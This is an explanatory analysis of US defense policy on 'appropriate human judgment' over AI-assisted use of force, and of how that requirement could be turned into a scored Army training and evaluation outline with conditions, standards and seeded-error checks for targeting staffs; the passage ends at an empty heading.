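# Writing "appropriate human judgment" as a military training task with conditions and standards

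## What "appropriate human judgment" requires in military AI policy

"Appropriate human judgment" is the requirement in United States defense policy that commanders and operators be able to exercise suitable judgment over the use of force when their weapons have autonomous functions. The phrase comes from the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09, and dates to the directive's first version in 2012. In military training, a developer writes down an action, the conditions under which soldiers perform it and the standard they must meet, and an evaluator then watches a unit and scores it. The US Army uses a training and evaluation outline for this. Whether the policy phrase can be written this way is an open question, and it matters in practice because staffs now use AI to help plan operations and choose targets.

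Suppose a staff officer in a brigade command post uses an AI decision-support system, which is software that recommends, ranks or drafts options for a human who decides. The software marks a vehicle on the map as an enemy rocket launcher and puts it at the top of the target list. The launcher will probably move in ninety seconds. In that time the officer could compare the recommendation with a drone feed that the software did not use (verification), reject or change it (override), refer the decision to the commander or the legal adviser (escalation), or just press "accept". If she accepts and the strike hits a real launcher, an evaluator could record the result but could not grade how she reached it, because no published US standard defines how much checking is enough in those ninety seconds or when she should have called someone.

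### A duty on the design of weapons

The directive's key requirement, in paragraph 1.2.a, is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed to allow" their commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected.

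The grammatical subject of paragraph 1.2.a is the weapon, and the duty it imposes concerns design. An engineering team meets that duty by building a system that allows human judgment. If an operator then approves every engagement without looking at the screen, neither the operator nor the engineering team has breached the paragraph.

The department then specifies some of what the design duty requires. So that operators can make "informed and appropriate decisions" about engaging targets, the interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by making clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An inspector can check all of this on the machine without an operator present.

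The directive's glossary has entries for "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but none for "judgment" or "appropriate levels". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the department for this when the directive was reissued, arguing that officials had reused the 2012 wording and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguities. There was, however, a diplomatic reason to keep the wording. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out in its annotated copy of the directive that the phrase had been a centerpiece of the American position in United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, so any change would have been very significant.

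The US government has also defended the vagueness on its merits, telling the UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term because no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. That is hard to dispute, since a ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds and a planning cell may have two days. But the argument only rules out one fixed level for all weapons. The department can still write down what judgment means for a particular crew with a particular system and a known amount of time, and military trainers routinely write requirements of that kind.

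### The clauses on training and on people

Separate paragraphs of the directive cover training, doctrine and the conduct of the people involved. The table lists those that matter most for a training standard.

| Paragraph | Who carries the duty | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2.a(1) | No office named | Establish training, doctrine, and tactics, techniques and procedures for the system in question |
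| 1.2.b | Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates the weapon | Act "with appropriate care" and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement |
| 2.4 | Under Secretary for Personnel and Readiness | Oversee and set policy for individual training, and for "the collective training programs of military units and staffs" |
| 2.9.b(7) | The military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies | Certify that operators have had training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures "to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
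| 2.9.b(8) | The same bodies | Establish and periodically review training, so that operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions |
| 2.10 | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Develop joint doctrine, procedures and training |
| 4.1.d(1) | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Verify before fielding that the system, its interface, its doctrine and its training "have been demonstrated to allow" appropriate judgment |

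Paragraph 2.9.b(7) comes closest to a training requirement for judgment, since it ties the policy phrase to a certificate. But the services certify that training took place, so an operator could earn the certificate without ever facing a wrong recommendation from the machine. The certificate is also only for operators, whom the department defines as people who operate a platform or weapon system. The next paragraph covers commanders, with the aim that they understand the system. A written exam can test that understanding, which is different from deciding well under pressure.

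Paragraph 1.2.b governs the conduct of everyone from the person who authorizes the weapon's use to the person at the controls, but it requires "care", which the department also left undefined. Paragraph 1.2.a(1) includes training as one of several ways to make the weapon predictable. The stated purpose of training, together with testing, is to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon functions as anticipated, keeps its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, and resists failure.

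The word "demonstrated" in paragraph 4.1.d(1) is more promising, because a demonstration needs someone to perform and someone to watch. But the demonstration only has to show reviewers that the whole package *allows* judgment, and the directive sets no standard for passing. Many weapons are also exempt from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by engaging objects rather than people. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

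The department used firmer language for machines. Its research and engineering chief must oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy", along with evaluation metrics for developmental testing. The same official must work with the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the department's AI principles. One of those principles is about human judgment, so on paper the department has already told two of its offices to turn a sentence about human behavior into testable requirements. The related guidance in the directive, however, concerns AI-enabled systems and not the staffs who use them.

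### Software that is not a weapon

None of these clauses clearly applies to the officer in the command post. Paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", and a program that recommends a target to a human is ordinarily not a weapon. The directive therefore doesn't cover most decision-support tools, including language models that draft plans or summarize intelligence.

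The boundary of what the directive covers is not clear-cut. The department counts a weapon as semi-autonomous when it uses autonomy for functions such as "cuing potential targets to operators" or "prioritizing selected targets", provided that the operator still decides what to engage. The same ranking algorithm could fall inside the directive when a manufacturer builds it into a launcher and outside it when a planning cell runs it on a laptop, even though the person using it faces much the same problem in both cases.

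*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that software that fuses sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and that doctrine and training should follow from that. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for updating the existing definitions. If the department accepted the CSIS view, the training clauses would apply to this software, and the services would have to decide who on a planning staff is an "operator" who needs a certificate. A tool that only advises, and leaves every selection to a person, might still be exempt.

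### The 2020 AI principles

The department's AI Ethical Principles apply more widely, to AI both in combat and outside it. The Secretary of Defense adopted them by memorandum on February 21, 2020. The five principles are that AI must be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under the "responsible" principle, department personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for the AI they develop, deploy and use.

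Here people are the subject and "exercise" is the verb, so the sentence imposes a duty on how people act. It covers the staff officer whether or not her software is a weapon. But it is so broad that it applies to both a programmer who labels training images and a general who approves a strike, and an evaluator cannot use it to tell whether either has complied.

The principles may no longer bind everyone they did in 2020. The 2023 directive reproduces them in full and requires AI in weapons to be consistent with them, so they apply to weapons as long as the directive is in force. Their status for other software is less certain. Early in 2026 the Pentagon ordered a new policy under which vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, and according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the order implied that officials would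 reassess earlier restraints. No public order rescinding the principles has come to light, but it would be unwise to base a training standard on them alone.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on June 5. It gives the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and requires a review of the directive every year after that. The update is meant to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum does not contain the word "judgment".

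Under the memorandum, commanders and heads of agencies "shall remain responsible and accountable", a phrase that appears in a passage on civil liberties, privacy and unlawful surveillance. The Council on Foreign Relations reads the memorandum as a whole as placing accountability for AI use in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. The Pentagon took a similar position in a statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that the human operator and the chain of command, not the software, are responsible for using an AI tool lawfully. The statement also cited Directive 3000.09 to support the claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which is hard to reconcile with the directive's own definition of an autonomous weapon.

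Policy documents tend to conflate responsibility, which is about who answers for a strike afterwards, with judgment, which is about what that person did beforehand. An officer who presses "accept" without looking is fully responsible for the result but has exercised no judgment. A training standard has to address what the officer does before pressing it.

The memorandum also gave the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to develop and implement an "AI for National Security Curriculum". The curriculum is meant to train relevant personnel to employ AI in accordance with guidance and to keep them literate in the capabilities, limitations and implications of current systems. That literacy would help the staff officer, who needs to know how her software tends to fail, but it is still knowledge, and the memorandum sets no level of performance for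 personnel. The White House did ask for standardized methods of testing and evaluation within the same 120 days, but for AI systems rather than the people using them.

The deadline for the new directive passed on September 3, 2026. As of December 5, 2026, there was no public sign that the department had issued one. An unpublished version may exist, but the January 2023 text is still the latest available to trainers outside the department.

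### The 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee used the same phrase in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defense policy bill, which it finished on June 10. The Arms Control Association says the requirement of appropriate judgment "has lacked a clear definition". By its account, the draft would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and to see that systems are "designed and employed" to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force".

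The first of those quotations marks a real change. Under the directive a weapon must *allow* judgment. Under the Senate text the department would have to make sure that people *exercise* it, and it is difficult to see how anyone could show compliance without observing people at work. The committee then spelled the principle out as a list. Systems must:

- permit supervision by human operators
- include methods for intervention or termination
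- include fail-safe mechanisms for manual control
- give controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- operate in compliance with international law, the rules of engagement and department policy.

Nearly everything on the list is a property of the machine, and a weapon could have all of these features while its crew used none of them. The features do show where to look for operator behavior. A stop control implies that someone knows when to use it, and records of target selection would let an evaluator compare what the system showed with what the operator did. But the committee left it to others to define the behavior that each feature requires.

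Much of this language came from bills that Democrats had introduced days earlier. The committee text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also includes substantial parts of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, whose Senate version is the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026). The Republican majority accepted the text into its draft, so the wording has support in both parties. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The draft would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could eventually give trainers realistic errors to use. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would be responsible for testing, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

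The House went further on decision-support tools. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, in the version a subcommittee released in May, would direct the department to update its policies, including Directive 3000.09, on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force". As quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee meant this to cover systems for "operational planning, target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". Weaponeering means matching munitions to a target to get the effect a commander wants. The updated policies would clearly apply to the officer with ninety seconds.

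Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that this would be a "big change". The department had used many such tools for strike planning in the war with Iran, he said, and Congress was now telling it to govern them. He explained that in a conventional targeting process, many planners with different expertise work on the same problem and check one another as they go. An AI system may consider the same factors, he said, but it is almost impossible to see how it reached its answer. If the tool takes over work that several specialists used to do, some of their cross-checking is lost unless the staff is trained to do it deliberately. William Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, agreed that AI in targeting calls for legislative oversight, but he worried that restrictions would not loosen quickly enough as the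 tools improve.

According to the committee's summary, the updated policies must set requirements for approval, oversight, testing, human involvement, auditability, operational use and rapid revalidation. The list does not include training. "Human involvement" could cover it, or could mean only that a person's name appears on the approval.

Neither text is law. The House committee approved its bill on June 4 by 44 votes to 12, as MeriTalk reported, and the Senate committee approved its own by 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The Senate bill stalled on July 14, when a motion to end debate on whether to take it up failed with 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 such motions normally need, as recorded in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). On December 3 lawmakers were still weighing what to put into the defense bill, The Washington Sun reported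 in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (December 2026). The two chambers must agree on one text before the president can sign it, and either provision could change or be dropped before then.

Doctrine may reach the staff officer sooner than legislation. The Joint Staff has reportedly revised its joint targeting doctrine, which guides staffs from a commander's objectives through choosing targets and weapons to assessing a strike. Such doctrine applies to a targeting staff whatever software it uses, so the directive's exclusion of non-weapons does not matter there. But the doctrine lays out a process, and an evaluator would still need to know how well a staff must carry it out.

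### Allied wording

American allies use similar phrases and leave similar gaps. NATO's 2021 principles for the responsible use of AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", the same words as the Pentagon's 2020 principles, and require clear human responsibility. The British Ministry of Defence uses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording makes clear that the requirement depends on the situation, but "involvement" is a weaker word than "judgment", since a person who only presses a button is involved. The ministry's main AI rulebook, JSP 936 of 2024, covers AI across defense, whether or not a tool is a weapon. It builds on a principle that human responsibility must be clear and that the means of human control must be well defined throughout a system's life.

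Australia followed with a defense AI policy in March 2026. An article published by the Australian Army found no published operational standard that units could train to alongside the country's policy commitments, so it includes draft procedures of its own.

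## How a training and evaluation outline works

The US Army's training and evaluation outline (T&EO) is a standard form for the kind of requirement that the Australian article found missing. Each outline breaks one task into steps that an evaluator can score. The task may be an individual one or a collective one, which a unit or staff performs together.

*Conduct Troop Leading Procedures* (2018) is a published collective outline for a company, a unit of roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. It covers the eight steps a company commander follows to turn an order from above into a plan: receive the mission, issue a warning order, make a tentative plan, start moving, reconnoiter, complete the plan, issue the order, and supervise preparations. A brigade staff uses a longer process for the same purpose. The outline is therefore a fair guide to how the Army scores planning and deciding, which are harder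 to observe than driving or shooting.

### Title, number and conditions

The task number is 71-CO-5100. The Army National Guard's *Company Training Management* (2024), a pamphlet for company commanders, explains these numbers. The first digits identify the proponent, the school or command responsible for the task. The letters give the echelon, here a company, and the last four digits are unique to this task.

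Titles can be very narrow. The U.S. Army's *Training fact sheet* (2024) uses the example "Conduct an Attack – Rifle Company (IBCT)", which applies only to rifle companies in infantry brigades. Companies in armored and Stryker brigades have their own attack tasks. A task on handling AI recommendations would probably be just as specific, so an outline for a brigade's targeting cell would not automatically cover a division's.

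In the conditions for 71-CO-5100, the task starts when the company receives an order or its commander begins planning in anticipation of one. The developer then lists what the company has: the order and its map overlays, the unit's standing operating procedures, all necessary people and equipment, and communications with adjacent units and higher headquarters. The setting is "dynamic and simple", and the enemy is a hybrid threat, meaning a mix of regular and irregular forces. At least four of the Army's eight operational variables (political, military, economic, social, information, infrastructure, physical environment and time) must be present.

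Companies should also practice the task under the threat of roadside bombs and, some of the time, in full chemical protective gear. The outline's box for night tasks is marked "No".

These conditions do not cover the quality of the information the company receives. The order arrives complete, and the developer did not allow for mistakes in it. For a staff working with AI recommendations, the accuracy of the information would be one of the most important conditions.

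The conditions also limit the rating a unit can earn. The developer wrote them for the highest level of difficulty, and a company can receive one of the top two ratings only if it performs the task under these conditions during an external evaluation, with evaluators from outside the unit. A company that completes every step perfectly in a classroom while its own officers keep score can't be rated fully trained.

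### The standard and the matrix

The standard opens with a general sentence. The company must use the procedures to make the most of its planning time, in accordance with the Army's manual on command and staff work, the timelines, the commander's intent, orders from higher headquarters and its own procedures. An evaluator could not score that sentence directly. The developer added figures for a rating of fully trained:

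- at least 85% of the company's leaders and 80% of its soldiers are present, measured against authorized strength
- the company gets a GO on 90% of all performance measures
- it gets a GO on 100% of critical performance measures
- it gets a GO on 90% of leader performance measures.

"Leaders" here means the company commander, executive officer, first sergeant, platoon leaders, platoon sergeants and section leaders, plus anyone else on the unit's roster whom the commander considers essential to the task.

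A phrase like "appropriate levels of human judgment" could easily replace the opening sentence, but the developer would still have to supply the figures and the steps for an evaluator to count.

The task evaluation matrix is a table that relates these requirements to ratings. The Army National Guard describes it as covering the operational environment, the shares of leaders and soldiers present, and whether the unit has had an external evaluation. It also specifies the training environment, which can be live, virtual (real people in simulators) or constructive (simulated forces). Commanders use the matrix before an exercise as well as after it, because it shows how hard the exercise must be for a unit to earn a given rating.

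### Steps, measures and marks

The steps fill most of the outline, and some are easy to check. Under the first step, the leader schedules one-third of the available time for planning and issuing the order, and leaves the rest to subordinates. If the company has six hours, the leader must issue the order within two, which an evaluator can check with a watch.

The third step, making a tentative plan, is much harder to observe. Leaders analyze the mission, enemy, terrain, weather, troops, time and civilian considerations. They develop one or more courses of action, play each one through against the enemy's most probable course of action, and compare the results. The outline then lists eight factors for choosing a course of action, including risk, time, casualties and, as the eighth, "professional judgment", which it doesn't explain.

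All of this takes up a single line in the scoring table, where the evaluator records whether unit leaders developed a tentative plan. He marks GO if they did it correctly, NO GO if they did not, and N/A if the step did not apply or he did not see it. Under the Army National Guard's rules, evaluators always score the numbered steps, but they score a sub-step only if it has a plus sign, which marks it as critical, or an asterisk, which marks it as a leader's responsibility. "Professional judgment" has neither, so evaluators do not score it separately.

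Evaluators have more discretion than the checklist suggests. According to the U.S. Army's fact sheet, an outline does not specify how a unit accomplishes a step, and leaders often need doctrine, unit procedures and experience to determine whether it succeeded. The format therefore already depends on expert observers, which should make it easier to use for a task that involves judgment. This discretion also makes ratings less consistent. If a step read "the staff reviewed the AI recommendation", one evaluator might give a GO to an officer who glanced at the screen, while another might expect her to open the drone feed.

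### Supporting tasks and references

A collective task depends on smaller ones, and an outline lists tasks that support it. Leaders trace these links downward in what the Army calls a crosswalk. In the Army National Guard's example, a company attack depends on a platoon providing supporting fire, which depends on a squad doing the same, which depends on what individual soldiers can do. A critical action may involve 10 to 30 individual tasks, and infantry leaders have 343 individual critical tasks to choose from. According to the Guard, proponents do not currently do the crosswalk, so each company commander must identify the tasks that matter most. A brigade staff would face similar work with an AI task. Before staff members could check an AI recommendation together, at least one of them would have to know how to find the sensor data behind it.

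An evaluator should look in the outline's references for the correct way to perform the task. The outline for the targeting process, *Training and Evaluation Outline Report*, is closer to the work of the staff officer with ninety seconds. Its primary reference is the Army's targeting manual, FM 3-60, and it also requires joint targeting doctrine and the manual on legal support. None of its references is a manual on AI, but they include the unit's own standing operating procedure. A brigade could already write into that procedure how its staff must check a machine's recommendation, and an evaluator could hold the staff to it.

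### Working out a rating

Because of an editing flaw, the outline for troop leading procedures lists each of the eight steps twice in slightly different words. It therefore has 16 numbered steps, while the scoring table has only eight lines. All 16 have the plus sign, so all eight measures are critical. For steps 1, 3 and 6, only one version has the leader's asterisk. If an asterisk on either version is enough, six of the eight are leader measures.

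An imaginary company has 120 authorized soldiers, 20 of them leaders. It brings 100 soldiers to an external evaluation, including 17 leaders. The evaluator marks GO on every line except reconnaissance, because the company never checked the weak points it had found during planning.

| Criterion | Needed for "fully trained" | Company's result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders present | 85% | 17 of 20, or 85% | Yes |
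| Soldiers present | 80% | 100 of 120, or 83% | Yes |
| All performance measures | 90% | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | No |
| Critical measures | 100% | 7 of 8, or 87.5% | No |
| Leader measures | 90% | 6 of 6, or 100% | Yes |

The company falls short because of one mark. The 90% threshold appears to leave room for a mistake, but with eight measures it does not, since seven out of eight is only 87.5%. Scoring all 16 printed steps would not help either. The company could then miss one and still reach 90% overall, but every step is critical and the threshold for critical measures is 100%. (The outline also marks more than a dozen sub-steps as critical, so a strict evaluator would have even more ways to fail the company.)

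Thresholds have also varied. The Army National Guard gives 80% as the minimum on leader measures for the top rating, while the 2018 outline gives 90%. The lower figure would make no difference in this example because every leader measure is also a critical measure.

An N/A mark can change the result. The summary block at the end of the outline has separate lines for the number of measures evaluated and the number of GOs, which implies that unobserved steps are left out of the calculation. If the evaluator had been elsewhere during the reconnaissance, the company would have scored seven out of seven and met every threshold. This is a serious problem for evaluating judgment, much of which happens in an officer's head. If she weighs a recommendation silently and presses "accept", the evaluator could mark the step N/A, and her score would not reflect how she made the decision. An outline for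 judgment would have to require some visible action, such as opening a second source or stating a reason aloud.

### From the evaluator's mark to the readiness report

The U.S. Army now uses three ratings for collective tasks, defined in its field manual *FM 7-0 Training* (2021). A "trained" unit (T) has advanced proficiency and no significant shortcomings. A "practiced" unit (P) has basic proficiency, with shortcomings that may take significant training to fix. An "untrained" unit (U) cannot perform the task. The 2018 outline dates from when the Army used five ratings, with "fully trained" at the top.

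The U.S. Army distinguishes evaluation, which is observing performance against a known standard, from assessment, which only commanders do. In a fact sheet, the Army describes the evaluator's rating as an opinion and the completed outline as a starting point for the commander's assessment. The commander also considers feedback from subordinate leaders, senior commanders and evaluators, and his own knowledge of the unit.

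According to the Army National Guard, a commander who disagrees with the evaluator may raise the rating by one level after talking to the next higher commander, or lower it without that conversation. He circles the new rating on the form and initials it. So if the evaluator rated the imaginary company "practiced", its commander could still assess it as "trained". This is reasonable in that one bad afternoon may not reflect a year of training. But it also gives a commander who wants to report good news an easy way to do so, which makes the 100% rule for critical measures less strict than it looks.

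Commanders then use the assessment in readiness reporting. Army headquarters approves a standard list of mission-essential tasks for each type of unit, and the commander's assessments of those tasks determine the unit's overall training level. A unit with an unusual assignment may adopt extra tasks, but these do not count toward the training level. Commanders separately report whether the unit could perform each mission-essential task, answering yes, qualified yes or no.

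These rules would limit the effect of any new outline covering human judgment. A brigade could train to it and score well, but its reported training level would not change unless Army headquarters put the task on the standard list. A proponent could instead add steps on AI recommendations to a task already on the list, such as a planning or targeting task. That would probably be quicker, and commanders would have a reason to take the new steps seriously.

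### Who writes the outlines

The proponent, the school or command responsible for a task, develops, approves and publishes the outline, basing it on Army doctrine. The Maneuver Center of Excellence is the proponent for infantry tasks. A local commander can make the conditions harder and choose which tasks to emphasize, but the proponent sets the standard. An officer who thinks a targeting task should include checks on AI would have to persuade the proponent.

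Three levels of publication govern the system. ADP 7-0 sets out the Army's training principles, including training to standard. The U.S. Army's *ADP 7-0 Training now available* summarizes the rule: evaluators should use the standards in the outlines, and commanders assess proficiency. FM 7-0 covers procedures, and Training Circular 7-0.4, *Training and Evaluation Outlines*, covers the form itself.

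The Training Management Directorate at Fort Leavenworth published the circular in August 2025, following others on after-action reviews, training meetings and event planning. The U.S. Army's *TMD publishes fourth TC in series* (2025) describes its contents. The first chapter defines the outline and its three elements, which are task, conditions and standards, and explains its uses in standardizing, evaluating and assessing training. The second covers the outline's components, including performance measures, critical measures, leader measures and evaluation criteria. An appendix covers individual tasks, which have the same structure and which noncommissioned officers select and sequence.

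The Marine Corps has training and readiness manuals for its occupational fields and types of unit. Each entry, called an event, has a code, a condition, a standard and a list of components, much like an Army outline. It also has a sustainment interval, the number of months before Marines must perform the event again. This interval would be useful for AI tasks, since a software update can make last year's training obsolete. Joint headquarters use the Universal Joint Task List, a catalog that the Joint Staff maintains. Its tasks come with suggested measures, such as hours or percentages, but no passing marks. A commander chooses the tasks essential to the mission and the conditions and measures that apply, then sets the level that counts as success. A joint staff could therefore score judgment as a percentage without changing the format.

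### How often soldiers use them, and what the marks miss

A standard has little effect if nobody trains to it. *Training and Evaluation Outlines (T&EO)* (Foo, 2019) reports what soldiers said about this in a project for the Army Research Institute, the Army's center for behavioral research, from January 2015 to January 2016. The 106 participants were 40 junior officers and 66 noncommissioned officers. Of these, 69 were at a combat training center, where units go for large exercises against a trained opposing force, and 37 were at a home station.

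Of the respondents, 39.8% reported using outlines at least 60% of the time when they assessed collective tasks. At least as many reported using them less than 40% of the time, and few fell in between. Foo found no significant difference between officers and noncommissioned officers, between the training center and the home station, or between soldiers in infantry, artillery and armor and those in other fields. Use seems to have depended on the individual. Some participants did not know what the outlines were or what T, P and U stood for, while others knew the outlines but found them unhelpful.

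Foo suggested that use of the outlines had declined substantially over 20 years, because a 1997 report had described extensive use at home stations. But she noted that the report gave no evidence for this, so there may have been no decline. She also expected use to rise as the Army began requiring units to use the outlines when reporting proficiency on mission-essential tasks. Her figures date from before that requirement took full effect, so they may understate current use.

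The survey covered platoon and company leaders and master gunners, but not brigade staffs. *WiN in Europe* (Heck, Talbot and colleagues, 2024) reports what observers saw of those staffs over two years at the Army's training center in Germany. The Army has a ten-stage training program for brigade staffs, but staffs often reported completing only one or two staff training events before they arrived. These were typically the fifth and sixth stages, so the staffs had skipped the basics. By comparison, a unit may work through 30 stages of collective training between team and battalion level over a standard training cycle. An outline on AI recommendations would compete for time in a staff training program that many brigades already don't complete.

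Foo also doubted that GO and NO GO discriminate enough between levels of performance. Her main evidence was a database of outline scores that the Army once kept at the Joint Readiness Training Center. A researcher compared company ratings from five units there and found that more than 70% of the tasks were rated "untrained". The units may have performed badly, but ratings clustered so heavily at the bottom can't show which unit was better. The evaluators also disliked the system, because they found the outlines too detailed, often filled them in long after the exercise, and got little from them for the discussions with the unit afterwards. Units also did not always perform the steps in the printed order. The Army dropped the database after several years.

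This matters for a task like verification, because an officer who checks one weak source and one who checks three strong ones could both get a GO. Foo made a related criticism of how developers break tasks down. In her view, a step-by-step list works extremely well for assembling a weapon but is not the best way to assess a team, whose performance also depends on communication and shared understanding.

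Foo asked participants whether they would prefer numerical scores, but she did not test a remedy. Participants had no clear preference for the main steps and strongly preferred GO and NO GO for the sub-steps. Officers seemed to like numbers more than noncommissioned officers did, but the difference was not statistically significant. Foo concluded that numerical scoring would fit better on the main steps. Follow-on work was to develop a five-point scale for those steps, with a description of observable behavior for each point, and a quick reference guide that included the quantity and quality of a team's communication.

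## Choosing the task: what existing judgment tasks show

The U.S. Army already asks soldiers to show judgment in scored tasks. The junior leaders' volume of its *Soldier's Manual of Common Tasks* (2008) includes a task on ethics and several on the law of war. These are individual tasks, so they are shorter than the outlines for companies and staffs, but they have the same main parts. The Army may have changed them since 2008, but they still show what happens when a training developer tries to turn a word like "judgment" into something an evaluator can mark.

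In the manual, the Army defines a standard as how well, completely or accurately a soldier must produce a product, perform a process, or both. A process is how someone works, and a product is what the work produces, such as a report. The definition does not include outcomes, meaning what happens as a result. For the staff officer with ninety seconds, comparing the recommendation with the drone feed is part of a process, her recorded decision is a product, and whether the strike hits a real launcher is an outcome.

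### "Resolve an Ethical Problem"

Under this task's conditions, the soldier has two field manuals, the Pentagon's ethics regulation and "a situation which requires you to make an ethical decision". There is no time limit. To meet the standard, he must implement a solution "based upon sound reasoning and judgment", using a shortened version of the Army's problem-solving process.

In four steps, the soldier defines the problem, identifies the laws, regulations and values that apply, develops acceptable solutions and implements the best one. The evaluator prepares a scenario, presents it orally or in writing, and marks one measure for each step. The soldier needs a GO on all four measures.

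"Sound judgment" is no more precise than "appropriate judgment", so the developer faced much the same problem as anyone trying to train to Directive 3000.09. The developer responded by putting the phrase among other steps. For the process measures, an evaluator can hear whether a soldier has defined the problem and can compare the laws he names with a list prepared in advance. But under the fourth measure, the soldier must have chosen a solution "which reflected sound judgment and analysis". Much like "professional judgment" in the outline for troop leading procedures, that line has no GO box of its own, so the evaluator has to include it in a single mark for the whole step.

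The standard also tests a product, because the evaluator marks the solution itself. But the developer supplied no scenario or model answer, so each evaluator decides what "best" means, and a GO in one unit may not be comparable with a GO in another. The standard does not really test an outcome, because a soldier answering a written scenario can only describe what he would do. He cannot "implement" the solution, or assess the results and modify the plan, as the final line of the fourth measure requires.

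In the U.S. Army's *The Ethical Reasoning Process*, one of the task's listed references, the soldier begins by filling in the blanks in a sentence: "What is the right thing to do about ___, given the facts that ___?" To make her reasoning visible to the evaluator, a targeting officer could take a few seconds to write a similar line stating what the software recommends, which independent evidence she has seen and what she still doesn't know.

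### The law of war tasks

The conditions for "Conduct Combat Operations According to the Law of War" are that the soldier is in a deployed unit, has subordinates, and is on a mission governed by the law of war. The standard is to conduct operations according to that law and "employ actions to prevent violations". This reads like an outcome standard, since it depends on whether the unit broke the law.

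For eight of the eleven measures, the soldier only has to list things, such as the duties of combatants toward civilians or the specific rules of engagement (the orders that say when troops may use force). The other three concern action, including protecting civilians and medical transports, preventing excessive force and enforcing the rights of prisoners. However, the evaluator is supposed to score the task at the end of law of war training, and the setup instructions do not call for a scenario, so a soldier could probably earn most of the marks in writing.

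The outline also contains a drafting error. The steps require the soldier to prevent the engagement of "unlawful" targets, but the developer wrote "lawful" in the matching measure. Read literally, the measure gives a soldier credit for stopping his unit from firing at legitimate targets. An evaluator would presumably spot the mistake, but a scored form leaves less room for loose wording than a policy document does, so someone would need to check that the steps and measures in an outline on AI match.

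A deeper problem with the outcome wording is that soldiers can meet it without exercising judgment. If no ambulance or civilian appears during an exercise, every soldier succeeds in preventing violations, including one who would have fired on an ambulance. Similarly, a staff that accepts every AI recommendation has a perfect record as long as every recommendation is correct.

A companion task, "Enforce the Law of War and the Geneva and Hague Conventions", comes closest to covering escalation. It includes a soldier's duties to disobey an order to commit a crime, obey the rules of engagement, and ask a superior to clarify an order the soldier presumes to be illegal. Its standard calls for behavior such as recognizing a violation and notifying the authorities, but the evaluator marks only whether the soldier identified or described these things. Describing the duty to question an order is much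 easier than questioning a colonel's order in person.

A more modest task in the same manual, "Enforce Compliance with Media Ground Rules", is a better model. The evaluator has another soldier play a journalist who wants interviews. Two of the four measures test what the soldier being evaluated knows about the rules. The other two require him to brief the journalist on any violations and report them to the chain of command or a public affairs representative, both of which an evaluator can watch. The standard only requires him to "identify the steps" for enforcing the rules, so the scoring is more demanding than the standard. An AI task would require a similar setup, in which someone stages a problem and the evaluator watches whether the soldier notices, corrects and reports it.

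### Which kind of standard suits an AI task

Outcomes are what everyone cares about, but a standard based on them would measure luck as well as judgment. An officer who presses "accept" without looking and happens to hit a real launcher would pass, while one who carefully compares two sensors and is fooled by a good decoy would fail. Luck might average out over hundreds of strikes, but a brigade staff in a training exercise will not make hundreds of comparable decisions.

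Under a process standard, the evaluator would grade both officers correctly. But people can perform the required steps without paying attention. An officer who knows that she gets a GO for opening the drone feed can open it and look at something else.

A product standard makes that harder, since she would have to record what she saw and what she decided. In training, the evaluator can also plant a wrong recommendation in the exercise, called a seeded error, and check the recorded decision against the known right answer. The Army's definition allows this because developers can express standards in terms of accuracy or the number of errors. An AI task should therefore combine process measures (whether she checked) with product measures (whether the recorded decision was right and the reason matched the evidence). It can leave real-world outcomes to the reviews that follow real strikes.

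### Tasks that name AI

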